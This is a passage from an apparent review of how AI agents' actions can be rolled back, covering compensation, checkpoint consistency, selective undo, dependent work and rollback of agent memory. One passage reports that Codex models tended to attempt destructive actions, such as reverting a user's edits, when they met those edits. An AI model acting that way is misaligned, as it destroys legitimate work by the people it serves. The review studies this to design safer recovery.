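A system that reverses actions one at a time can become inconsistent if one of the reversals fails. Suppose an agent creates an account for a new customer, opens a subscription, charges a card, and books a delivery and an installer. The user then cancels. The system cancels the installer and the delivery, but the refund fails because the card has expired, so the customer has paid for something that won't be delivered.

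If the first two reversals were exact, the system is back in the state it was in after the agent's third step, $a_3(a_2(a_1(W_0)))$. This state is consistent, but nobody meant it to last. Skipping the refund and continuing the rollback would be worse, because the system would close the subscription and delete the account, leaving a payment that no longer belongs to any customer.

Retrying the refund works for temporary faults, such as an overloaded payment service, but not for an expired card. The retry needs an idempotency key, because the earlier refund may have gone through even though the confirmation was lost.

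The system could also rebook the delivery and the installer. This makes sense if a temporary technical problem triggered the reversal and the user still wants the order. It doesn't help if she wants to cancel, and the delivery slot may no longer be available.

A person can find solutions that nobody programmed, such as a refund by bank transfer. However, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that the user may be asleep or offline when her help is needed. Some steps, such as paying a non-refundable deposit, have no compensating action, so the user has to decide what should happen instead.

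Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, combine several of these responses. When one of an agent's actions fails, their system retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. It reverses the earlier actions only if both fail, starting with those that depend on others. If one of these compensating actions fails, the rollback stops and the user receives an error report, so she at least knows that the job is unfinished. The system also assumes that a tool with no known compensating action has no lasting effects, so it could skip a sent email and report a complete rollback. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification.

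*Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a more cautious design. Each compensation has to pass the same checks as any new action, and the system can hand over to a person when it finds no permitted repair. It adds compensations to the history as new entries and deletes nothing, so that person can see how much of the reversal was completed.

None of these sources measured how often reversals stop halfway. Few agent products can reverse actions this way. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public reports on 38 harnesses and runtimes and found none that offers compensation for an agent's external effects. Langflow and Letta came closest, but they only clean up their own records when a later step fails. Companies can build compensations with general workflow software such as AWS Step Functions or Camunda. Even then, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*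 (2026) warns that reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with other agents that have since worked on the same data.

### The domino effect

One way to remove an inconsistency is to roll back the other part too, but this can start a chain reaction. Suppose one agent writes code and another tests it. Both save a checkpoint at 10:00 and later ones on their own schedules:

- The coder sends code at 10:05, 10:25 and 10:45, and saves checkpoints at 10:20 and 10:40.
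- The tester sends results at 10:15 and 10:35, and saves checkpoints at 10:10 and 10:30.

At 10:48 the coder crashes.

| Agent that goes back | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | 10:40 | It crashed |
| Tester | 10:30 | It has the code from 10:45, which the restored coder has not sent |
| Coder | 10:20 | Its 10:40 state includes the results from 10:35, which the restored tester has not sent |
| Tester | 10:10 | Its 10:30 state includes the code from 10:25 |
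| Coder | 10:00 | Its 10:20 state includes the results from 10:15 |
| Tester | 10:00 | Its 10:10 state includes the code from 10:05 |

The agents saved four checkpoints after 10:00, but none can be part of a consistent cut. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the domino effect in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, and describe three ways to prevent it. The agents can coordinate their checkpoints so the saved states are always consistent with each other. They can attach information about their checkpoints to their messages, so the recipient knows when to save an extra one. Or they can log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, so a restarted agent can repeat its work exactly.

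The unpredictable events in an agent's run include the language model's responses, which Crab logs for agents that run inside the sandbox. A restore may combine files from turn 3 with an agent process from turn 2. If the agent just continued, it would repeat turn 3, and a command that adds a line to a file would add it twice. Crab instead answers the agent's repeated requests from the log, without carrying out the actions again, until the agent has caught up with the files. The files therefore don't have to be rolled back to turn 2.

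The five tools in the 1,735-run test avoid the domino effect more simply, by restoring only what the checkpoint covers. Users lose less work this way, but they get the inconsistencies that Wu and colleagues measured.

### Restore points that fit the task

A system can also refuse a rollback that would undermine later work. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. One subtask reads the participants' calendars and proposes times, and another picks a time and sends the invitations. If the calendar data turn out to be out of date, the software can easily restore and repeat the first subtask, but the invitations may then be for a time that is no longer proposed.

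DART works with agents whose developer has divided the task into subtasks with explicit steps. After a failure, it identifies the subtask that failed and considers only the checkpoints of that subtask. Besides the subtask's starting point, these come from points that the developer has reviewed and that meet four conditions:

- DART can tell exactly which subtask the point belongs to.
- The subtask has reached a complete result there that it can hand over.
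- Repeating the work from there would not reopen other subtasks.
- The rules on outside effects allow a return to that point.

DART then rejects any checkpoint whose restoration would undo something that a later, finished subtask has used, or would roll back past an effect that the rules protect. It restores the latest remaining checkpoint, $c^\star(f)=\max \mathcal{A}(f)$, where $\mathcal{A}(f)$ is the set of checkpoints that remain after failure $f$. If the set is empty, it reruns the whole task.

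Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling forms and diagnosis. The table covers the difficult cases, in which the agent had already committed some work. It gives the median number of repeated actions and the median time from the failure to the next milestone.

| Task | Run everything again | Return to the start of the subtask | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 actions, 25.8 s | Failed | 1 action, 2.5 s |
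| Scheduling form | 29 actions, 34.7 s | Failed | 1 action, 1.1 s |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 actions, 21.2 s | Failed | 2 actions, 2.1 s |

DART's advantage was smaller against a fourth method, which went back to a coarser restore point defined in advance. It also succeeded in navigation and diagnosis, repeating four and five actions respectively. On ordinary failures, every method succeeded, and DART repeated as many actions as the other local methods. DART and LangGraph's checkpoints differed only on the scheduling form with committed work, where LangGraph always failed and DART always succeeded.

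Across 47 attempted recoveries, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. Yang and colleagues judged none of the rollbacks unsafe and none of the blocks unnecessary. But with only 35 rollbacks, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 8%.

The researchers caused all the failures themselves, at points where the software could detect them. DART doesn't check for silent errors, such as a wrong discount that every tool accepts. It also needs someone to describe the subtasks and their dependencies in advance, which Zhuang and colleagues note makes DART hard to use for open-ended work. Rerunning the whole task is not always safe, although Yang and colleagues say it is. In the meeting example, it would presumably send a second set of invitations.

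### A test for everyday use

The tests with random checkpoints and those with planned failures do not show what happens when people use rollbacks in their own work. *PrecogUI* (2026), which describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, also used controlled tests. It reports that 12.4–18.6% of test episodes needed a recovery and that 69.7–73.1% of those then succeeded. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* found that checkpoints and Git-based undo have some of the weakest public records of actual use.

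A better test would start with a random sample of rollbacks that users had requested, recorded with their consent. Reviewers would ask each user what they wanted to undo and keep, then compare the answer with the resulting state. They would count separately how often parts of the system were inconsistent with each other, how often this changed what the agent did next, and how often somebody had to repair the result. They would also repeat the rollbacks on copies of the system, with every part restored to the same moment, to see how many of the errors the agent would have made anyway.

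If partial rollbacks often left parts of a system in disagreement but these disagreements rarely needed repair, a list of the parts that a rollback leaves unchanged would probably be enough protection. If repairs were often needed too, tools should restore matching parts together by default and ask the user before doing otherwise.

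## Whether later work by people and other agents can be kept

A rollback can leave a system consistent and still destroy work that somebody did after the agent acted. In the discount example, restoring the whole customer table loses all four of the colleague's edits, but reversing the agent's changes field by field, after checking for later changes, keeps them.

The result depends on how much data each check covers. The colleague edited four different records, but she changed the discount in only one of them:

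| Check before restoring | Discounts reset to 5% | Discounts left for a person | Colleague's edits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Whole table unchanged since 10:00 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Record unchanged since 10:00 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Discount unchanged since 10:00 | 39 | 1 | 0 |

A narrow check lets the system restore more, but it can miss links between fields. Suppose the company gives discounts above 10% only to customers with two-year contracts, and the colleague extended one customer's contract because she saw the 15% discount. The discount is unchanged, so the system would reset it. The customer would then have a two-year contract without the discount that justified it.

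### Experiments with files, databases and Git

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested several ways of removing an agent's edit from a text file that somebody else may have changed since. One was a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file. It removes the agent's edit if no later edit overlaps with it.

The researchers used four small files with different character sets and line endings. They combined these with four situations and three recovery policies, which gave 48 trials. All four files gave the same results:

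| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original text restored | Original text restored | Original text restored |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit lost | Nothing restored, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Later edit lost | Nothing restored, later edit kept | Nothing restored, later edit kept |
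| No saved copy available | Agent's edit held back | Agent's edit held back | Agent's edit held back |

The merge did better than the simple check only when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, both policies left the agent's mistake in place, so somebody still had to fix it.

The database tests used SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. When somebody had added a row to a new table, undoing the table's creation by dropping it erased the row too, even though dropping a table looks like the exact inverse of creating one. The database then matched its original state exactly, so it would have passed a test that only compared the two states. Waghmare and Sufi therefore argue that a recovery test should check separately whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work is still there.

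Dropping a table can also leave an internal table behind. SQLite may create one to hold the counter when a table numbers its rows automatically, and it remained, empty, after the original table was dropped. It is probably harmless, but the database is not exactly as it was.

Another test is close to the discount example. The agent's tool had committed an update before it returned a result, so SQL's own `ROLLBACK` command had nothing left to cancel. The researchers had saved the old values and used a conditional update instead. For one customer in the discount example, this could be:

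`UPDATE customers SET discount = 5 WHERE id = 17 AND discount = 15`

In the experiment, the conditional update restored the old value when nobody else had made changes or when somebody had changed a different row. When somebody had changed the same row, the condition matched nothing, so the later value remained.

A "soft reset" is the usual way to undo the latest commit (a saved set of changes) in Git while keeping the files as they are. It worked for ordinary commits, but if the agent's commit had completed a merge, the reset restored the files without the markers that tell Git a merge is in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, because the command referred to the latest commit. The colleague's file was still on disk but no longer part of the branch's history. Git's `revert` command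 avoids this problem because the user names the commit to undo.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and used only two small sets of test data for each database or Git scenario. The experiments are good evidence that such failures happen and how, but they don't show how often.

### Changes to the same structure

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of selective undo, using agents that change their own harness, for example by adding tools or editing settings. In each of 300 tasks, the agent made one change and a second, legitimate change followed. The system then had to undo only the first. A trial succeeded if the first change was gone, the second was intact and nothing else had changed.

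The researchers compared three methods. A full snapshot restores the entire harness. An effect-scoped snapshot saves and restores only what the first change touched. EvoUndo, their own method, has a language model write a recovery program that uses values saved before the change.

| Method | Second change in a different structure | Second change in the same structure |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
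| Effect-scoped snapshot | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the test's design, because restoring a full snapshot always removes the second change. The decline in the last column is more informative. The second change there altered a different item in the same structure as the first, so the two did not really conflict, but the best method still failed in 47% of cases.

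Undoing a change to an ordered list can erase later work. Suppose a harness passes each request through steps A and B. The agent puts a rate limiter, R, at the front, and somebody later adds a logging step, L, at the end. The list is now R, A, B, L, and undoing the agent's change should give A, B, L. If the system had saved the whole list as one value, restoring it would give A, B and lose the logging step. To avoid this, the system has to treat R as a separate item, as Baseline does when it undoes list operations.

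EvoUndo's recovery programs also need suitable commands. In a separate set of 600 tasks, the model produced 478 useful changes, but 197 came with recovery programs that failed when the researchers tested them from a range of starting states. The first commands covered settings, prompts, tools and routing. With only these and general feedback on each error, the model repaired none of the 197 programs within four attempts. After the researchers added commands for ordered lists, files and other structures, it repaired 180.

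In the selective-undo test, EvoUndo never succeeded in a case where the effect-scoped snapshot failed. Sah and colleagues suggest that written recovery programs may be more useful for state that software cannot save and restore directly, but they did not test this. For ordinary data, saving the affected values in small enough units seems the better choice. Neither method was tested on outside services.

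### Work that relied on the undone value

The ten quotes are harder to deal with than the colleague's edits. The second agent read the 15% from the customer table and used it elsewhere, but changed nothing in the table, so a field-by-field check finds no conflict.

Databases have a related problem called a dirty read, in which one transaction reads data that another has written but not yet committed. If the database then cancels the writer, the reader has relied on a value that was never committed. The database has to cancel the reader too, along with anything that relied on the reader, which is called a cascading abort. Most databases prevent this by hiding uncommitted data from other transactions.

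That protection did not help in the discount example, because the database committed the 15% at 10:00, before the user had accepted the change. The second agent read data that was valid by the database's rules but still provisional for the user. Keeping the change on a private branch would have hidden it until she accepted it. Once other agents can read the value, somebody has to decide what to do about the work that relied on it.

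One option is to undo all the later work that depends on the action being rolled back. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (2026) formalizes this for programs that communicate by messages. If action $b$ depends on action $a$, a rollback of $a$ has to undo $b$ first, and it leaves independent actions alone. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) applies ideas from databases to groups of agents, including a cascade that aborts every operation that depends on a retracted one. But some later work can't be undone, such as sending a quote that a customer may already have accepted.

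Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat different kinds of dependent work differently. Their system manages a memory that several agents share. When somebody retracts an entry, it follows the recorded links to everything derived from that entry:

- It revokes other beliefs that depended on the entry.
- It withdraws summaries and profiles so that agents can rebuild them from the remaining sources.
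- It marks reversible actions for compensation.
- It records irreversible actions as "leaked", so that people know about them.

Li and colleagues give the example of a support agent that wrongly believes an order qualifies for a refund. If another agent retracts this belief, MemTX withdraws the customer summary based on it and flags any refund already paid, but doesn't carry out the compensation itself. The researchers checked 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system and found none in which the cascade missed a recorded dependent. While testing, they found and fixed a bug that had caused it to miss some.

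In the discount example, MemTX's rules would flag the ten quotes as leaked. The company could then withdraw them, honour them or call each customer. Flagging seems the best default for messages that have left the company, because the right response depends on facts the software probably doesn't have, such as whether a customer has already signed. By contrast, software can recalculate a sales forecast based on the 15% without breaking a promise to anyone.

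Some dependent work should stay as it is. Suppose one of the ten customers has a signed contract for a 15% discount, and the second agent consulted it before writing the quote. The quote is correct whatever the database contains. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, build this idea into a system that repairs an agent's work after somebody finds a faulty memory. Let $F$ be the faulty memories, $A_0$ everything that software can reach from them by following recorded dependencies, and $S(v)$ the sources of step $v$ other than the user's request. In slightly simplified form, a step in $A_0$ survives if

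$$\exists\, p \in S(v) \text{ such that } p \notin F \cup A_0,$$

which means that at least one of its sources is independent of the fault. The order of events does not count as a dependency, so work isn't suspect just because it came later.

The rule can keep too much, because it keeps a step if one sound source supports even part of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets a destination and a budget. The rule keeps the plan if a sound source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

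### Why dependence is hard to trace

All these methods require knowing what relied on what, which is difficult with agents because they read far more than they use. As Lyu and colleagues note, an agent may search a whole code repository. The results go into its context, where they may or may not influence what the model writes next. A log can therefore record that the second agent received the 15%, but not whether the figure affected a particular quote.

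Suppose the second agent had listed all customers first, then sent the ten quotes, plus 30 more to customers whose discounts had not changed. If the system treats everything an agent has read as a dependency, it flags all 40 quotes. If it relies on the agent to name its sources, it may miss some of the ten, because the agent could have used the figure without naming it.

Wang and colleagues' system requires software that records the sources of each step as the agent works. The system overlooks affected work if the record omits a source, and discards good work if the record includes a false one. In their main test of 150 cases, the system gave a correct new answer in 85.3% of cases and kept all the sound memories. The best alternative, which relied on a language model's judgement, gave a correct answer in 77.3%. But when the researchers reused the repaired memory, the original failure returned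 in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. The system's narrower repair needed 41.8% fewer model calls but probably left more of the fault's effects behind. The test also assumed that somebody had already identified the faulty memories, and it covered only the agent's own memory and work, not effects on other people.

MemTX has the same weakness, since it never repairs anything without a recorded origin. This matters most for work done by people. If the colleague saw 15% on her screen and quoted it on the phone, no log connects what she read to what she said.

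Later work can also depend on an agent's action across several companies' software. *AI Resilience Part 5*, a post by the backup software vendor HYCU, describes a hypothetical agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity in Salesforce. A planning system then recalculates the forecast, and a workflow in Jira, a project-management tool, moves staff to other projects. Meanwhile, the account executive adds notes from an important customer meeting. Restoring the old record could erase her notes, while correcting only the sales opportunity could leave the forecast and the staffing plan wrong. A log of the agent's own actions would not be enough for recovery, because it would leave out the later changes made by other systems and people.

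An alternative is to notify the affected agents of the rollback, as CoAgent does for other changes, and let each work out what depended on the old value. The second agent would learn that the discount is now 5% and could prepare corrections for the quotes that need them. This avoids tracing every link in advance, but the system still has to identify which agents read the value, and those agents have to judge correctly whether it affected their work.

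### Who should settle a conflict

When a rollback and a later edit conflict, software can resolve the conflict by a rule or leave it to the people affected. The main argument for automation is that later edits are common. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that users changed the code in 59.0% of a collection of real coding sessions. Most such edits probably never conflict with a rollback, but if every later edit led to a question, users would soon approve the suggestions without reading them. Waiting for an answer also leaves the mistake in place. If the system leaves the 15% discounts alone until somebody replies, more quotes may go out.

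Rules can settle some conflicts well. A three-way merge can handle edits in separate paragraphs, and MemTX lets a source with more authority replace an entry from a source with less. If two sources have equal authority, MemTX sets the new entry aside for the user to review. It also rejects a write based on an old view of the data if somebody has since committed a different value, whatever the writer's authority. If applied to rollbacks, the same check would stop the system from overwriting the colleague's 20% with the old 5%.

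But a rule about authority or timing doesn't show why somebody made an edit, and the person who asks for the rollback may not know. In the discount example, the user knows that the promotion was a mistake but may not know what the colleague promised the customer. The system should therefore ask the colleague about the 20%, so it needs to record who made each edit.

A model could also judge the conflict, but the evidence so far is mixed. Tan and colleagues tested nine models on 200 programming tasks. While the agent worked, their software inserted a small change that conflicted with the task, along with a message saying the user had made it. This lowered the share of solved tasks by 7.7 percentage points on average, and 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the conflicting code. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest models tested, lost 1.3 and 1.8 points, while the weakest lost 16.5.

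Agents may also revert a user's edits that should be kept. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions for the model to clarify conflicts with the user before continuing.

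These two sources support asking which version to keep rather than always keeping the same one. A model that always kept the user's edits would have failed Tan and colleagues' tasks, where the inserted code was wrong, and one that always removed them would destroy good work. However, neither source tested rollbacks, and the models had help they might not have in practice. In Tan and colleagues' main test, a message accompanied each change, whereas someone who edits a shared record usually doesn't tell the agent.

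Software can reasonably merge edits automatically if they change separate items and no known rule links those items. If both edits affect the same value, or someone outside the company has relied on it, the system should ask the person whose work could be lost. It also needs a safe default until she replies, such as pausing new quotes to the affected customers.

### Rollbacks while others are still writing

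These recovery experiments provide little evidence about people and agents who keep working during a rollback. Waghmare and Sufi let each later edit finish before the recovery began. Sah and colleagues' "concurrent" test covers changes made between the agent's action and its undo, not simultaneous ones. Lyu and colleagues ran agents at the same time, but no agent's finished work was rolled back.

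A check for later edits can miss one made between the check and the write. Suppose the system reads a customer's discount and finds 15%. The colleague changes it to 20% a second later, and the system then writes 5%, overwriting the colleague's change. The conditional SQL update prevents this because the database checks and changes the value in one step. A file merge usually reads the file, computes a new version and writes it back, so a colleague's save in between can be lost unless the software locks the file or checks it again. A remote service may support neither conditional updates nor locking.

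New dependent work can also appear while the system is searching for existing dependent work. If the second agent sends an eleventh quote at 10:46, a list compiled at 10:45 will miss it. This is a reason to correct the discount before dealing with the quotes, although causal reversibility requires dependent actions to be undone first. The system could undo the quotes first if it blocked access to the affected records during the rollback, but everyone else would have to wait.

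Common agent benchmarks do not fill this gap. According to *Always-On Agents*, AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an agent's action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action based on outdated state. The experiments described here also don't measure how many edits a rollback destroys, or how much dependent work it misses, while other people and agents are still writing.

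## Whether the agent's memory should be rolled back too

A rollback that preserves everyone else's work can still leave the agent remembering things that no longer exist. In the discount example, an agent that keeps its context from 10:45 may extend a promotion that the rollback just cancelled.

Restoring the context to 09:59 creates the opposite problem. Suppose the user had asked for "the spring promotion" and the agent took the 15% from last year's price list. After the restore, the agent has the same request and finds the same list, but has no record that 15% was wrong, so it will probably raise the 40 discounts again.

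Some designers restore the agent's context together with the environment, some keep the context and add a notice about the rollback, and others restore the context and carry over only what is still valid.

### Restoring the context or adding a notice

Replit restores the agent's memory along with the files, and Cline offers this as an option. The memory then matches the restored files, but the agent loses everything it learned after the checkpoint. This matters little if the user writes the next message, because she can tell the agent what it needs to know, for example to use this year's price list. It matters more if the agent rolls back on its own, because no user is there to tell it.

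Planarian keeps the agent's context and adds a notice of the rollback. The agent can still use what it had learned, such as which table holds the discounts. But it has to check every earlier tool result against the notice and work out that the 15% discount is gone from the database while the email is still in the recipients' inboxes.

The notice can also get lost, because many harnesses replace older parts of a context with a summary when it grows too long. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. A summary that dropped the rollback notice but kept "raised 40 discounts to 15%" would leave the agent worse informed than before.

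### Carrying over only what is still valid

Whether a memory remains valid depends partly on the recovery boundary. A claim about something inside the boundary, such as the 15% in the database, becomes false if the rollback restores the old value. A claim about an external effect, such as the email, stays true, and the agent needs it to avoid sending the email twice. A lesson such as "last year's price list is out of date" doesn't depend on the restored state and stays useful as long as the old list is in the folder.

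AgentRewind leaves this sorting to the agent. At any step, the agent can ask for a list of up to 80 checkpoints, each with a description of what the model did next and which files changed. The agent picks one and must write a note to its restored self, for example about ideas that proved wrong and alternatives to try. AgentRewind then restores that checkpoint and adds the notes from all rewinds so far to the context as a single message. The notes are free text, and the software doesn't check whether they are still true.

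*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR). Before each action, RIR saves the environment and the history of the current attempt. The agent can request a rollback and give a reason, but it can't carry one out. The same model, called separately as a reviewer, decides whether the attempt should continue.

The reviewer also checks the attempt at intervals, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. Each review that lets the agent continue produces an urgency $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next one:

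$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max}-L_{\min}).$$

With the default limits of 4 and 8, RIR reviews an attempt again after four steps if the last review raised concerns, and after eight if the attempt is going well. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, RIR first narrows the search to the part of the history that probably contains the mistake. It then looks there for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, to keep as much good work as possible.

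RIR keeps its memory outside the checkpoints, in four fields:

- $G$, the objective of the task, which never changes.
- $E$, knowledge about the environment, such as what the agent has observed and which conditions an action needs.
- $H$, milestones that earlier attempts reached, recorded as history.
- $F$, an analysis of why the latest attempt failed.

If the system goes back from step $t$ to step $r$, the environment $s$ and the history $h$ return to their earlier versions, but the memory moves forward:

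$$(s_t, h_t, G, E, H, F) \rightarrow (s_r, h_r, G, E\cup\Delta E, H\cup\Delta H, F_{\text{new}}).$$

$\Delta E$ and $\Delta H$ are the new entries. The new failure analysis replaces the old one, so the agent doesn't receive several conflicting explanations.

No field describes the present situation, which the agent should learn only from the restored history. The prompt also requires the model to state the condition under which each cause of failure applied. "The command failed while the agent was in the bedroom" is acceptable, but "the command does not work" would discourage the agent from ever trying it again. RIR depends on the model to follow these instructions.

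In the discount example, $E$ could contain the fact that the price list is from last year, and $F$ the explanation that the agent had not checked its date. The 15% in the database would not belong in either. RIR has no field for external effects that persist, but the sent email could go into $H$ as something an earlier attempt had done. The agent would then need to understand that the email, unlike the 40 changed records, still has consequences.

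### What each part contributes

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has between 5 and 12 hidden requirements, and after a failed submission the agent learns only about the first one it has not met. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind solved 87.8% of the tasks. Agents that carried on from the failed state solved 62.2%, and agents that started again with notes solved 78.0%. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind solved 51.2%, compared with 33.7% for carrying on and 43.1% for starting again, but its lead over starting again was not statistically significant.

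One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then build a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged test files that had to stay unchanged, but the agent ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode and overwrote them. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. Starting again restored them but erased the agent's repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the catalogue step with its repairs intact and a note about the damage the wrong mode had caused.

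Yu and colleagues tested RIR on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) and GAIA (questions that require web searches, code and files). They compared it with five other methods on three models:

| Model | RIR, average success | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 47.0% | 43.9% (Reflexion) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 62.9% (ReAct) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.5% | 73.5% (Reflexion) |

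Reflexion restarts the task with a written reflection on the failed attempt, while ReAct has no recovery mechanism. ReAct still came second with DeepSeek-V3, so all but one of the recovery and correction methods did more harm than good with this model. The worst, GA-Rollback, also restores earlier states but reached only 47.7%. On ScienceWorld it rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for RIR, so a system that rolls back too readily can do worse than one that never rolls back.

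Both groups also tested their systems with parts removed, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the three answers. The first column of figures is for GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, and the others are for ScienceWorld. "World" means the files or the simulated environment.

| After a failure | AgentRewind | RIR, Qwen3-14B | RIR, DeepSeek-V3 | RIR, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback, no notes | 62.2% | 31.4% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
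| World and context restored, no notes | 51.2% | 35.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| World restored, context kept, notes added | 65.9% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| World kept, context restored, notes added | 43.9% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| World and context kept, notes added | Not tested | 34.0% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| World and context restored, notes added | 87.8% | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

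Restoring both and adding notes performed best every time. With AgentRewind, restoring both without notes did worse than no rollback. A likely reason is that Zhuang and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable continuation, so an agent with the same context tends to make the same decision. RIR without notes did slightly better than no rollback, perhaps because Yu and colleagues withheld the notes only from the agent, and the reviewer still had them when it chose where to roll back to.

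The closest test of Planarian's answer is the row in which AgentRewind restored the world and kept the context. This gained less than four points over no rollback, even though the agent had both its notes and its full context. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the abandoned actions and conclusions interfered with later decisions. Restoring only the context produced the lowest figure in that column and left the agent unaware of changes that were still in the files.

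The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Zhuang and colleagues built their tasks around operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which favours rollbacks, and a checker told the agent when it had failed. On Qwen3-14B, RIR beat the version without notes by only 1.25 points, or about three of the 271 tasks. Yu and colleagues also prove that a system that can choose any restore point can do at least as well as one limited to some of them, if it makes the best possible choices. But the proof assumes both systems have the same options for what to remember, so it doesn't help to choose between the three answers.

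### When the lesson is wrong

A lesson kept after a rollback can also be false. Yu and colleagues describe a household task in which the agent has to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picks up a hand towel. Because it can hold only one object, every later attempt to pick something up fails with the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer concludes that the objects can't be picked up, and RIR stores this conclusion about the cloth the task requires.

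The fourth rollback returns to the start, with the agent's hand empty. The agent could now take the cloth, but its memory still lists this as impossible, and it picks up the towel again. The run fails after 100 steps and nine rollbacks. The memory contains a temporary condition written as a permanent rule, which the instructions expressly forbid.

In another failed run, the agent had to mix paper with red paint. The paint was in an art studio, and the agent apparently carried a cup of it to the workshop. RIR then recorded that the workshop "holds exactly" a list of objects that included the cup. Any rollback to before the trip would make that entry false. So the memory contained a claim about the current state, which its design was supposed to exclude.

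Wrong lessons don't always do harm. In a third run, the agent failed to pick up a battery because the agent was in the wrong room, but the stored explanation was that the command was worded wrongly. The rollback happened to return the agent to the right room, where the same command worked. These cases show how errors can survive a rollback, but not how often they do, because Yu and colleagues selected the cases as illustrations.

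### Rolling back long-term memory

Notes from one task disappear when the task ends, but an agent's long-term memory may influence its work for months. *Always-On Agents*, the survey that found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, attributes much of the risk in such memory to the authority that old records acquire. For example, a stored preference can silently determine the settings of a later tool call.

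Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, describe a version-control system for this kind of memory. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem adds the change to an append-only log and saves a snapshot of the entire memory as a new version. If $e_1,\dots,e_{t_j}$ are the changes up to version $v_j$, the snapshot is

$$S(v_j)=\operatorname{snap}(\langle e_1,\dots,e_{t_j}\rangle).$$

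ChronoMem uses a pointer to mark the active version of the agent's memory, and the agent reads only from that version. To roll back, ChronoMem loads an old snapshot, moves the pointer and removes the later versions.

Users rarely know version numbers, so they can instead write something like "go back to before we discussed the Paris trip". ChronoMem stores a short description of what changed in each version and searches these descriptions in two ways, by matching words and by comparing meanings. It combines the two rankings by giving each version $v$ the score

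$$\sum_{m}\frac{1}{k_0+\operatorname{rank}_m(v)},$$

where $m$ runs over the two searches and $k_0$ is a constant, often 60. A version that does well in both searches therefore comes out ahead. A further model then reorders the best candidates.

ChronoMem's main weakness is choosing which version to restore. On LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, it picked the right version for only 20.5% of requests, and the right version was among its top five for 38.9%. On MemoryAgentBench, which has frequent updates, the paper reports 33.4% for the first choice in its results table but 39.4% in its text. A wrong choice is serious because the rollback removes the later versions, so a product should at least show the user what would change before rolling back. Even a list of five candidates would often not include the version the user wants.

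Su and colleagues also tested whether an agent answers as if the later events had never happened. The agent read the whole conversation, received a rollback request, and then answered questions about the earlier state. The table shows the range of results across three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | LoCoMo (F1 score) | MemoryAgentBench (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback instruction only, memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8% | 0–1.2% |
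| Full history, with an instruction to ignore later events | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Search for relevant passages, no rollback | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

ChronoMem answers correctly more often than it picks the right version, probably because neighbouring versions contain many of the same facts. The setup in the second row is similar to keeping the context and adding a notice, and its result is further evidence that models have difficulty ignoring text that is still in their context. Part of the gap may come from the length of the full history, though, and larger models would probably do better.

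Restoring the whole memory, like restoring the whole customer table, also erases later changes that should be kept. If the user had told the agent at 10:30 that she prefers short reports, going back to 09:59 would erase that preference. Su and colleagues support only a single line of versions, with no way to merge the preference back in. MemTX would keep it, because it withdraws only one entry and whatever depends on that entry.

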